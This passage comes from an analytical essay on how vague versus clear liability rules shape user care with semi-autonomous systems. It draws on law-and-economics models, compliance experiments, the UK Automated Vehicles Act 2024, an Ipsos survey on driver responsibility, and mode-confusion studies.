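What the user does depends on how much of the loss they expect to bear. Suppose first that a clear rule makes the user liable for the whole loss if they make fewer than two checks and for nothing if they make two or more, and that the user understands it. Suppose next that the same rule applies but the user wrongly sees only a 10% chance of having to pay after fewer than two checks, perhaps because they think the provider nearly always gives refunds. Finally, suppose that the law requires "reasonable checking", and the user expects to be liable with probability 1 after no checks, 0.9 after one, 0.5 after two and 0.05 after three.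 The user's own expected costs are then:

| Checks | Clear rule, understood | Clear rule, misjudged | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 20 = £20 | 0 + 0.1 × 20 = **£2** | 0 + 1 × 20 = £20 |
| 1 | 2 + 10 = £12 | 2 + 0.1 × 10 = £3 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = £11 |
| 2 | 4 + 0 = **£4** | 4 + 0 = £4 | 4 + 0.5 × 6 = £7 |
| 3 | 6 + 0 = £6 | 6 + 0 = £6 | 6 + 0.05 × 5 = **£6.25** |

The user who understands the clear rule makes two checks, which gives the lowest total cost, £10. The user who misjudges the rule makes none, and the total cost is £20. Under the vague standard the user makes three checks, one more than is worthwhile, and the total cost is £11. With these numbers, misjudging a clear rule adds £10 to the total cost while a vague standard adds only £1, though other numbers could reverse this.

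The extra check under the vague standard costs £2 and lowers the user's expected payment from £3 to 25p, a saving of £2.75. Of that saving, 50p comes from the smaller loss and £2.25 from the lower chance of having to pay at all. Users who are trying to escape liability can therefore find it worth taking precautions that prevent very little harm.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, express the same two effects in general form. Let *x* be the amount of risk a person takes, *B(x)* the benefit to that person and *L(x)* the expected loss to others. The best level, *x\**, is where a little more risk would add as much loss as benefit, so that *B′(x\*) = L′(x\*)*. Nobody knows in advance what limit the court will set. *F(x)* is the probability that the limit turns out to be lower than *x*, in which case the person pays the whole loss. The person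 therefore expects to gain

*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*,

and at the best level a little more risk changes this by

*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*.

The first term is the added loss that the person expects not to pay for, which encourages carelessness. The second is the cost of a higher chance of having to pay, which encourages caution. People take too much risk if the first is larger and too little if the second is larger. Calfee and Craswell show that people may be too careful even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

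A vague standard can also make people careless. Suppose the user thinks that courts decide almost at random and expects a 30% chance of liability however many checks they make. Their expected costs for zero to three checks are then £6, £5, £5.80 and £7.50, so they make only one check. They have less reason to check because they think checking won't affect the verdict.

Courts could correct some of these distortions by changing what people have to pay. To discourage too much care, they could charge a careless user only for the loss that proper care would have prevented. In the example, a third check would then save the user at most £1, so nobody would pay £2 for it. The traditional remedy for a low chance of punishment is to raise the penalty in proportion, which would mean tenfold damages for the user who thinks the chance is 10%. Calfee and Craswell find that the right multiplier is often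 much smaller, and in this case tripling would be enough, with expected costs of £6, £5, £4 and £6. But the user's 10% estimate was mistaken, and a user who didn't hear about the tripling would carry on as before and owe three times as much.

Uncertainty is unpleasant for users even when it hardly changes what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. The user in the example has the same reason to accept a clear rule requiring three checks, even though that is more than anyone needs. Following the rule would cost £6, slightly less than the £6.25 the user expects to pay under the vague standard.

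All of this assumes that users know the chances of liability and weigh them calmly. Calfee and Craswell modelled parties who maximise profit and are indifferent to risk, which describes an insurer better than a user ordering ink.

### How people read a vague rule

People seem to respond differently to vague law and weak enforcement, even when both give them the same chance of escaping a penalty. Someone who only calculated would treat the two alike. *Are all legal probabilities created equal? (2009)* reports studies in which several hundred students in Israel and the United States answered questions about versions of one hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was always the same, but the students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but poorly enforced. The overcautious user in the example may therefore be less common than the calculation suggests.

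A likely reason is that people interpret a vague rule in their own favour. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) tested this with a simple game in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*. Each of 1,620 Americans moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light and over a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they finished. The rule given in the instructions was to wait until the light turned green, which happened after 12 seconds. Nobody punished those who broke it.

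When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of people waited for green, compared with 39% when it turned yellow for the last three seconds before green. The share who moved on red stayed the same, so the yellow light affected people who would otherwise have obeyed. They gained three points, or about 15p, by moving as soon as the light turned yellow.

The rule was plain in both versions, with one condition that depended on something everyone could see. Moving on yellow clearly broke it, because yellow is not green. Yet an in-between state that the rule didn't mention was enough to give people an excuse. In a follow-up study, ambiguity also made people disapprove less of those who bent the rule.

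Other people's behaviour also affected compliance. In the version without a yellow light, compliance fell from 58% to 47% when participants saw an earlier player jump the red light at once, and to 39% when that player waited nine seconds before going. Seeing a player obey raised compliance only from 58% to 64%. Combining a bad example with the yellow light reduced compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that one excuse is enough for many people and a second adds little. At least 31% of participants waited whatever the light and the other player did.

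The game had no penalty, so it could not make people cautious for fear of liability. It shows how vagueness affects people's willingness to follow a rule, but in real cases that effect would have to be weighed against this fear.

In the experiments reported in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008), rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when people had no information about what others did. When people had that information, rules and standards had different effects, and learning that others were disobeying had a much greater effect than learning that they were obeying. A second study found a similar interaction between vagueness and self-interest. Self-interest and information about others are usually both present when someone uses a semi-autonomous system, because supervising it is tedious and users can see or hear that others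 are neglecting it.

People also adjust their idea of what is reasonable. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* cites research in which the standards people set for reasonable conduct in contracts depended on how uncertain the situation was and whether they stood to gain or lose. A user in a hurry may sincerely believe that one glance at the basket was reasonable. This is a harder problem than dishonesty, because reminding them to be reasonable won't change their mind.

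### The case for vague standards

Specific rules work better, up to a point, than vague ones, which people can misread in their own favour. *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) reports five studies in which specific rules led people to make ethical decisions more often than general rules did. The specific wording left people less room to rationalise a bad choice, and the researchers ruled out fear of being caught as the explanation.

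But the specific rules had no effect on conduct they did not explicitly cover, whereas the effect of a general rule depended less on the kind of conduct. A rule that users must check the price and the seller would do little to make them notice that the cartridge is for the wrong printer. Adding a general rule to a specific one brought no further benefit, perhaps because people used the specific rule to interpret the general one. If the terms require "two checks and reasonable care", users may conclude that making two checks is enough to count as reasonable care.

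People can also exploit a specific rule deliberately. *Behavioral Equity* (Feldman and Smith, 2013) defends the vague, moral language of equity, a branch of Anglo-American law that judges have long used to stop people from taking advantage of loopholes. Vague language makes it harder for people to stay just inside the limit because they can't tell exactly where it is.

The two-check rule is also open to box-ticking. A court can verify from a log that a user pressed "approve" twice, but not that they read anything. If a press takes 10p worth of time, the user can avoid liability for 20p instead of £4, while the expected loss remains £20 and falls on someone else. The clear rule then leads to as much loss as the misjudged one did, even though this user understands it perfectly. Observable triggers often have this weakness because attention is harder to observe than a button press.

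The strongest argument for standards is that they can suit people who assume the law matches what they think is fair. A court applying a standard such as reasonable care also relies partly on shared ideas of how people ought to behave, so someone who has never read the law may still guess correctly what the court would decide. The same person is likely to get the at-will rule wrong, although it is clear in all four ways.

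This argument works best where customs are old and shared. Drivers have a fair idea of what careful driving looks like, but nobody yet has a comparable idea of how often a careful person checks an AI agent, so "reasonable care" gives its users little to go on. Vague standards are easier to justify when they apply to the companies that build these systems, because companies can afford legal advice and have engineers who could find ways around a specific rule.

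### A boundary that moves and divides

The checking example also yields predictions for shifting boundaries. Suppose the two-check rule applies in only one of an agent's modes, and the provider bears the whole loss in the other. A user who isn't sure which mode is on puts the chance of the first at *q*. Making no checks then has an expected cost of 20*q* pounds, making one check 2 + 10*q* pounds, and making two checks 4 pounds. Two checks are cheapest whenever *q* is above 20%.

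A user therefore doesn't need to be certain of the mode to behave well. They could think the provider is probably responsible and still make both checks, because checking is cheap compared with the possible loss. This weakens the pessimistic argument, whose first premise requires users to know "roughly" what they answer for. However, users who put their chance of liability below 20% stop checking altogether. The user who saw only a 10% chance could have known the rule exactly but been 90% sure that the system was in the mode where the provider is responsible. And a user who always checks, to be safe, spends £4 an order even in the mode where they aren't liable.

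Partial responsibility affects how many checks a user makes, even when everyone knows the shares in advance. Calfee and Craswell note that their *F(x)* can stand for the fraction of a loss that a court assigns to someone, if that fraction grows with their carelessness. The vague-standard column then describes a user who is certain to bear 100%, 90%, 50% or 5% of the loss, depending on how many checks they make. That user makes three checks. A fixed share has the opposite effect. A user who knows they will bear 30% of any loss, however careful they were, makes only one check, for the same reason as the user who thought courts decided at random.

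Incentives to check can weaken further when responsibility both changes with the agent's mode and is shared. Suppose the user who bears a fixed 30% thinks there is only an even chance that the agent is in the mode where this share applies, and so expects to bear 15% of the loss. Their expected cost is then £3 with no checks and £3.50 with one, so doubt about the mode, combined with a modest share of the loss, leaves them no financial reason to check.

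These calculations also leave out the interval that may occur each time a boundary moves, when the system has started to change state but has not finished. Experiments on vague rules suggest that many users will probably interpret this interval, like the yellow light, in whichever way saves them effort. Legislators can make this less likely by stating who is responsible during the interval, and designers can help by making its start and end easy to see.

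Dividing responsibility also affects the provider's incentives. Calfee and Craswell analysed contributory negligence, a rule under which a careless injurer pays only if the victim was careful. They found that it makes injurers less careful, because they may avoid paying for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. If a provider has to pay for its agent's mistakes only when the user made two checks, it saves money when users skip a check because they were confused about the mode. The provider therefore gains less from preventing mistakes and has a financial reason not to fix the confusion.

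## Automated driving: a boundary that switches on and off

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest example of a boundary of responsibility that shifts with the driving mode. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so nobody has observed how drivers behave under it. But its text is detailed enough to trace a driver's responsibility through each stage, and the government has surveyed the public about who they think is responsible.

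### The British scheme, stage by stage

Driver assistance leaves the driver fully responsible. Responsibility moves only in a car that the government has authorised as an automated vehicle.

Such a car must pass a "self-driving test", which requires a feature that can drive safely and legally while nobody monitors the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The legal line therefore falls roughly between engineers' Level 2 and Level 3. The authorisation specifies how the feature switches on and off, and where and in what conditions it may drive. Each car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, regulators will be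 able to fine the entity or suspend the authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law.

While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the user-in-charge if they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, including its use of signals and lights. This immunity covers prosecution and penalty charges, but does not determine who compensates an injured person, which is mainly a question for insurers.

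For every other purpose, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. The Department for Transport says that they must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, keep within the alcohol and drug limits, and be able to take over. They don't have to watch the road, and they may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if they need to take over. Using a mobile phone remains illegal.

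The motorway driver who was reading a message on a phone when the car hit a van is responsible for both the collision and the phone use if driver assistance was on. If an authorised self-driving feature was on instead, the driver would be responsible only for the phone use. A driver who had learned the rule as "I don't have to watch the road" would correctly expect not to be responsible for the collision in that case, but could easily assume that using the phone was allowed too.

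The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user-in-charge has chosen to leave. Users lose it if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where it isn't authorised, or if they know that someone else has. If there was no tampering, a user keeps the immunity even when the feature comes on where it isn't authorised, so ordinary users don't have to memorise the list of authorised roads.

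### The transition demand

When a car needs its user to drive again, it issues a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to make rules ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and then give a further alert. It must also deal safely with a user who does not respond.

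| Stage | Is the person responsible for how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance on, or no feature on | Yes |
| Self-driving feature on | No |
| Transition demand issued, period still running | No |
| Period over, person has not taken control | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed demand |
| Person driving again | Yes, except for the results of something the car did earlier that careful and competent driving could not prevent |

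Unlike the yellow light in the experiment by Molleman and colleagues, the transition period has its own rule. A user is immune for the whole period, even if they spend it finding their glasses, and becomes responsible when it ends.

The boundary is less clear just after a handover. Suppose the car swerves towards another lane, hands back control and hits a motorcycle two seconds later. The person is liable if their driving in those two seconds contributed to the collision by falling below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". So although the scheme is built around an observable switch, liability here depends on a vague standard, when the user has least time to think about it.

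The person may also have to prove which state the car was in. In a criminal trial, a defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with a missed demand, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A driver who remembers seeing an indicator light will presumably need the car's data to support that memory.

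When an authorisation covers several features, ministers must specify how each one switches on and off in a way that makes it possible to tell which is on at any moment. The wording leaves open who must be able to tell, so a record that an investigator reads afterwards might be enough, even if the driver saw nothing at the time.

In one case, the immunity does depend on what the user could know. The government can suspend an authorisation while the car is on the road, which would make its user fully responsible for the driving. But if the user could not reasonably be expected to know of the suspension, they keep the same immunity as before. The Department for Transport has asked how companies should tell users about such changes.

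The length of the transition period is also undecided. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which has shaped the rules in the European Union, Japan and the UK, sets a minimum of ten seconds with visible and audible warnings. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 300 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The British Act does not specify a length, and a newer draft UN regulation leaves each manufacturer to justify its own.

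A fixed minimum period for taking back control would be easier for drivers to learn, but a variable one could be adjusted to conditions, such as an empty motorway or approaching roadworks. If each manufacturer chooses its own period, a driver who changes cars may have less time than they expect. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport sought evidence on whether to set a minimum, whether the demand to take back control should vary with the situation or the user, and whether different makes of car should present it in the same way. It also asked whether users-in-charge need special training.

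### Which parts are in force

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but only Part 7, on general matters such as how ministers make regulations, took effect at once. Ministers are bringing in the rest in stages. The first stage, on 1 January 2026, extended existing offences about tampering and unsafe vehicle parts to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of Part 5, on permits for self-driving passenger services, followed on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on how companies market driver assistance begin on 7 January 2027.

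Neither of the 2026 stages included the user-in-charge's immunity. Part 1, under which the government authorises vehicles, was still not in force in June 2026. Only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge, so nobody in Britain could be one at that point.

### What the public was asked

*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the Department for Transport. Ipsos questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 across the UK online between 28 and 31 March 2025. The respondents belonged to an opt-in panel, and Ipsos weighted their answers to match the population by age, gender, region, work, education and social grade. About three-quarters held a UK driving licence.

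The central questions were about seven names. Five are for driver assistance features: Tesla's Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' SuperCruise. The other two are for self-driving features. Automated Lane Keeping System is the general term for a feature that can drive a car on motorways for long periods, and Drive Pilot is a Mercedes-Benz brand.

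For each name, respondents said whether the feature, when on, needed no attention, some attention (the person must be ready to take over in some situations) or full attention (the system helps but the person is fully in control). They then said whether the person in the driver's seat had no, some, shared or full legal responsibility. They could answer "don't know" to either question.

Ipsos counted only "full" as correct for driver assistance. For the two self-driving features, it counted "none" and "some" as correct, and "shared" and "full" as incorrect.

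### Nearly the same answer for both kinds of feature

By this scoring, 45% of people were right about their legal responsibility with Autopilot on, but only 20% with the Automated Lane Keeping System on. The difference comes almost entirely from the scoring. The table's last column leaves out people who answered "don't know" about responsibility and is calculated from the published percentages.

| Feature | Kind | Full attention | Full responsibility | Don't know (responsibility) | Full responsibility, among those with an answer |
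|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | Assistance | 33% | 45% | 23% | 58% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Assistance | 36% | 47% | 22% | 60% |
| Autopilot | Assistance | 35% | 45% | 25% | 60% |
| SuperCruise | Assistance | 34% | 42% | 34% | 64% |
| BlueCruise | Assistance | 27% | 38% | 40% | 63% |
| Automated Lane Keeping System | Self-driving | 42% | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| Drive Pilot | Self-driving | 32% | 41% | 32% | 60% |

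Ipsos scored "full responsibility" as the correct answer for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and 45% of respondents chose it for each. Ipsos scored the same answer as wrong for the other two features, but 50% chose it for Automated Lane Keeping System and 41% for Drive Pilot. If respondents had known which features leave the driver fully responsible, the last two figures should have been far lower than the first two.

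The correct answers about Autopilot are therefore weak evidence of knowledge, like the South Dakotans' correct answers about reporting a felon.

To place the boundary correctly, a respondent had to choose "full" for Autopilot and "none" or "some" for Automated Lane Keeping System. At most 20% were right about Automated Lane Keeping System, so at most 20% can have been right about both.

Moss and colleagues conclude that people understood their legal responsibility better than the attention required for driver assistance, and that the reverse was true for self-driving features. (One sentence in the report gives the opposite result for self-driving features, but the report's own figures contradict it.) Both results fit one pattern. For all seven names, 8 to 12 percentage points more people chose "full" for responsibility than for attention, which raises the responsibility score where "full"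 is correct and lowers it where "full" is wrong. Quite a few people evidently think that a driver can give less than full attention and still be fully responsible.

### Other explanations for the similar answers

Unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. Almost half of respondents did not know how much attention BlueCruise needed, and about a third did not know how much Drive Pilot needed. But among those who didn't answer "don't know", between 58% and 64% chose "full responsibility" for each name, with Automated Lane Keeping System and SuperCruise tied for the highest share.

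Misleading names are a better explanation. When Ipsos asked what an Automated Lane Keeping System does, only 23% correctly said that it controls steering, speed and lane position on motorways. Another 35% thought it gently helps with steering, and 22% thought it only warns a driver who is drifting out of lane. A person who answers "full responsibility" because they think the system only gives warnings is applying the rule correctly but has misunderstood what the system does.

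The names of parking features misled people in the other direction. Autopark assists a driver, while Automated Valet Parking parks the car by itself. Yet 42% of people thought Autopark needed no input from the driver, compared with only 34% for Automated Valet Parking.

Ipsos also asked about general descriptions such as "a driverless car", which leave less room for this kind of confusion. People's answers differed only modestly from those for the brand names. For "a driverless car", 39% said the person in the driver's seat had full legal responsibility, and 15% said the person had none. For "a self-driving car", the figures were 44% and 8%. Among those who didn't answer "don't know", 48% put full responsibility on the person in a driverless car, compared with 60% for Autopilot. Only 29% of all respondents said a driverless car needed full attention, so at least a tenth held the person fully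 responsible without saying that full attention was needed.

The answer options make the exact scores unreliable. A person who shares responsibility has some of it, yet for self-driving features Ipsos counted "some" as correct but "shared" as wrong. If "shared" also counts as correct, the score for both Automated Lane Keeping System and Drive Pilot rises from 20% to 27%, which is still low. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, "some" best describes the responsibility of a user-in-charge, who must still be sober, licensed and ready to take over. Ipsos also accepted "none", which understates that responsibility, but only 3% chose it for either feature, so counting it as wrong would change the scores little.

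A more serious problem is that in March 2025 the British government had not authorised any car under the Act, and the immunity was not in force. A person using Drive Pilot on a British road would legally have been the driver, just like a person using Autopilot. The questions did not ask respondents to imagine that the new rules applied.

In the same survey, Ipsos also asked whether it was possible to buy a car in the UK "today" in which an individual is not responsible for how the vehicle performs a driving task. It scored "no" as correct, and 59% chose that answer. But anyone who inferred from this that the person in the driver's seat must be fully responsible with Drive Pilot on would have been marked wrong on the Drive Pilot question. Moss and colleagues warn that the answers they call correct "may or may not reflect the legal position", and that nobody should draw legal conclusions from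 the results.

The survey is therefore good evidence that the public did not distinguish the two kinds of feature by name, but weak evidence that people misunderstand the user-in-charge rule, which most of them had probably never heard of. It can be a baseline for measuring whether drivers learn the new rule from publicity, as American teenagers seem to have learned about marijuana law. Drivers would still have to learn which features the rule applies to.

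### A collision and a list of permitted activities

More people correctly held the person in the car responsible when Ipsos described a crash. In the scenario, a driver using Autopilot on a motorway looks down to answer an urgent text. A coach ahead brakes unexpectedly, and the car brakes slightly but bumps into it. Asked who was primarily responsible, 66% chose the person in the car, 9% the manufacturer and 5% the coach driver, while 19% did not know. When the scenario named BlueCruise instead of Autopilot, 64% chose the person in the car. Both figures are about 20 points or more above the shares that gave the person full legal responsibility when Ipsos asked about the features without a scenario.

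A concrete case may be easier to judge, but this question was also easier in other ways. "Primarily" is a weaker word than "full", the driver was plainly doing something wrong, and Ipsos did not specify legal responsibility, so respondents may have been assigning moral blame. Ipsos also did not repeat the scenario with a self-driving feature, where the person might have been watching a film lawfully. Anyone who always blames the person in the driver's seat would have answered both of Ipsos's versions correctly.

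Respondents also knew some of the practical limits better than the legal rule. The figures below show the share of respondents who wrongly thought the person in the driver's seat could do each activity while the feature was on.

| Activity | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take hands off the wheel | 35% | 32% | 22% |
| Watch TV on a built-in screen | 15% | 18% | 13% |
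| Use a hand-held phone | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| Sleep or drink alcohol | 5% | 8% | 5% |

These figures bear on how much a user needs to know for liability to make them careful. Thirty per cent of people gave the driver less than full responsibility with Autopilot on, but only half as many thought the driver could use a phone. Some of those who were wrong about the law would therefore still avoid using a phone, one of the more dangerous things their mistake might seem to permit. The rest of the problem is uncertainty, since 24% did not know whether the driver could use a phone and 30% did not know whether the driver could take their hands off the wheel.

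Adding the word "Supervised" reduced by ten percentage points the share of people who thought they could take their hands off the wheel. It barely changed beliefs about legal responsibility, with 45% of people describing it as full without the word and 47% with it.

Some people misjudged even a simple, familiar feature. Ipsos explained that cruise control maintains a set speed, then asked how much attention a driver using it needs to pay on a motorway in moderate traffic. Only 62% said full attention, and 25% said the driver need only be ready to take over in some situations. For adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, 55% said full attention.

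### The confident and the unsure

Moss and colleagues identify two groups among the people who did not answer correctly. "The Confident but Mistaken" say they understand the technology but often get it wrong. They were more likely than others to be men, under 35, graduates, Londoners, from minority ethnic groups and in professional or managerial households. They were also more likely to hold a licence and to have driven with an assistance feature. "The Unsure" tended to answer "don't know". This group included more women, people over 55, people without a licence and people with fewer qualifications.

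People who had used at least one of twelve listed features, such as adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance, gave wrong answers about legal responsibility more often than people who had used none, even though at least 79% of each feature's users said they understood it very or fairly well. Among people who drive or have driven, 58% had used at least one of the features.

| Feature | Wrong, had used assistance | Wrong, had not |
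|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 38% | 24% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 34% | 25% |
| Autopilot | 36% | 24% |
| SuperCruise | 32% | 17% |
| BlueCruise | 28% | 14% |

They were also more likely to think that, with Autopilot on, a driver could use a hand-held phone (21% against 6%) or sleep or drink alcohol (9% against 1%).

The published comparisons don't establish that using these features teaches people the wrong rule, because they cover one characteristic at a time and can't separate experience from age. Young drivers were much more likely to have used the features, at 73% of those under 35, and young people were wrong more often in general. Forty-eight per cent of people under 35 gave a wrong answer about responsibility for Full Self-Driving, compared with 32% of all respondents. Liking technology may also lead people both to buy such cars and to expect too much of them.

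Some of the apparent overconfidence is a greater willingness to answer. For Full Self-Driving, 36% of men and 29% of women were wrong about responsibility, while 17% of men and 28% of women said they did not know. Men were therefore also right more often, at about 47% compared with 43% of women. Willingness to answer is unlikely to explain all of the gap between people with and without experience, particularly in their answers about sleeping and drinking, but the survey doesn't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

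The groups most likely to be wrong also varied between questions. Asked about "a self-driving car", 59% of people without experience of assistance features were wrong about legal responsibility, compared with 53% of all respondents. People aged 55 to 75 were also wrong 59% of the time. On this question, respondents were marked wrong if they placed full responsibility on the person in the seat. But when asked about "Automated Lane Keeping System", experienced people were wrong slightly more often than inexperienced ones (66% compared with 61%), so no single tendency to be too trusting or too cautious explains every result.

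Whatever its cause, the pattern gives less reason to expect drivers to learn the rule from everyday use, just as Kim's dismissed workers had not learned the law from losing a job. Confident and unsure people also pose different risks. Many of those who are unsure don't drive, and Moss and colleagues think they may be more willing to learn because they recognise the gap in their knowledge. Confident people are more likely to drive, and those who are wrong have little reason to check the manual.

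Answering this survey correctly was easier than judging responsibility on the road, because Ipsos named the feature and told respondents that it was on. The survey did not ask who is responsible during a transition demand or after a missed one, when a user-in-charge has to notice that responsibility is about to change.

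## Knowing which mode the system is in, and being able to act

Ipsos told its respondents which feature was on, but drivers have to work that out for themselves. Suppose a car's owner knows exactly how the law treats its driver assistance and self-driving features. The owner presses the button for self-driving, but the traffic is moving too fast for that feature, so the car switches on only driver assistance. It holds its lane and speed just as it would when self-driving. The owner misses a small icon on the dashboard and gazes out of the side window, knowing that a user-in-charge may do this and mistakenly believing they are one. Knowing more law would not have prevented this mistake, and the owner is liable if the car hits something.

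### How mode confusion arises

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which state an automated system is in. It becomes dangerous when someone acts in a way that would suit the assumed state but not the actual one (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020, *Who’s in charge?*). The idea comes from aviation, where pilots surprised by their automation ask what it is doing, why it did that and what it will do next (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024, *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*). Kim, Novakazi and colleagues expect drivers, who are amateurs by comparison, to suffer more from such confusion.

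Drivers may not know which mode the car is in because different modes can look and feel the same, or because the mode can change without their noticing. Novakazi and colleagues cite Endsley's six-month trial of a Level 2 car, in which Endsley recorded several episodes of confusion after mode changes that gave no clear signal. A signal does not always help. Kim and colleagues cite road studies in which drivers did not know which functions were active even though the display showed the current mode.

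Intervening can also confuse drivers about which functions are still on. A Level 2 system usually combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with lane-keeping, which steers. Touching the brake may switch off both functions or only one, depending on the make of car. A driver who learned the system in one car can therefore be wrong about the next, or can believe they have taken over completely when one function is still on.

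Novakazi and colleagues want "mode awareness" to include knowing what each mode requires of the driver, as well as which mode is active. Drivers need to know both, but using one term for them hides a practical difference in how mistakes can be corrected. Training can teach drivers what each mode requires, but if a driver is wrong about which mode is active, only something in the car can correct that when it matters.

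### What drivers expect after they intervene

Kim and colleagues surveyed 838 licensed drivers online between December 2022 and February 2023. Most lived in the United States or Britain, and 229 had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. The researchers described a driver braking, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator while an automated mode was on, and asked who would mainly control speed, distance and steering afterwards. For Level 3, they also described a request from the car for the driver to take over. The table gives the share of people who answered "the driver".

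| What happens | Speed, Level 2 | Speed, Level 3 | Steering, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 87% | 83% | 77% | 52% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 46% | 43% | 94% | 85% |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 86% | 82% | 44% | 41% |
| Car asks the driver to take over | Not asked | Over 90% | Not asked | Over 90% |

People mostly agreed about how using a control affects the matching function, such as how turning the wheel affects automated steering. They split almost evenly on whether turning the wheel cancels speed control and whether pressing the accelerator cancels automated steering. On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people on both sides seem to have been fairly sure of their answers.

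The researchers then compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of nine car brands. All nine cancel speed control when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. None cancels it when the driver turns the wheel, though nearly half of respondents expected it to. A driver with that belief might steer onto a slip road, assume that cruise control is off, and find the car accelerating towards its set speed.

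The answers about steering are harder to mark as right or wrong. Turning the wheel switches off lane-keeping in only five of the nine brands, while 94% of people said the driver would be steering. But Kim and colleagues point out that most lane-keeping systems only assist, so a driver could reasonably say that they are "mainly" steering even while the function is on.

At Level 2, these mistakes don't change who is legally responsible, because the driver always is. They affect whether the driver is ready to take over the part of the task that the car has stopped doing. At Level 3, the same mistakes could be about who is responsible. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge must be in a position to control the car but not be controlling it. Whether a user-in-charge who briefly presses the accelerator becomes the driver depends on how that car's feature switches off. In the survey, 40% of people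 said they would not put their hands on the wheel after pressing the accelerator in a Level 3 car, and 34% said the same about braking.

Respondents were much less uncertain when the car made an explicit request, with 95% saying they would put their hands on the wheel. They agreed less about how to complete the handover. They could choose several methods, and 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55% pressing the brake, 46% turning the wheel and 34% pressing a button. If a car recognises only some of these actions, a driver could believe they have taken over when the handover is incomplete.

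### A road test with two modes

Surveys ask people to imagine a car, but in June 2019 Novakazi and colleagues put 20 drivers on real roads in the San Francisco Bay Area, for about 90 minutes each at rush hour. Their modified Volvo had a Level 2 feature that drivers could switch on at any time, and what seemed to be a Level 4 feature that worked only in dense traffic. Whenever the second feature was on, a test driver in the back seat was driving with hidden controls. Before the drive, the researchers had explained both modes and the driver's responsibility in each, in writing and in person.

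The modes were unusually easy to tell apart. When the Level 4 feature came on, the steering wheel locked, the dashboard changed its appearance and the central screen offered apps such as YouTube. When the traffic thinned, the car prompted the driver to take over and allowed up to a minute for this.

Yet in interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 drivers placed responsibility correctly in both modes. Most felt responsible in both. Ten said they felt responsible with the Level 4 feature on because they were still in the driver's seat, and four because they could switch it on and off. Some drivers made the dangerous mistake of feeling less responsible at Level 2, because the car steered so well that their input seemed unnecessary. Many overlooked the hold-the-wheel icon until a chime sounded.

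Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers lacked mode awareness, but their interviews can't rule out other explanations. A locked steering wheel is hard to overlook, and some drivers probably knew the mode, remembered the explanation and felt responsible anyway. This is especially likely because the researchers asked about felt moral and legal obligations, not about who would have to pay. The sample was also small, and everyone was using the car for the first time. The study is weaker evidence of poor mode awareness than it is evidence that a distinct mode and a recent explanation are not enough to make people feel responsible only when they are.

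In their master's thesis *Who's in charge?*, Erhardsson and Lidander (2020) reanalysed the Volvo data and interviewed frequent users of a Level 2 system. One kind of responsibility they identified was a duty to monitor the situations that the driver trusts the car less to handle. A driver who sees responsibility this way will feel responsible for monitoring fewer situations as their trust in the car grows, even though their legal responsibility at Level 2 stays the same.

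### What regular users report

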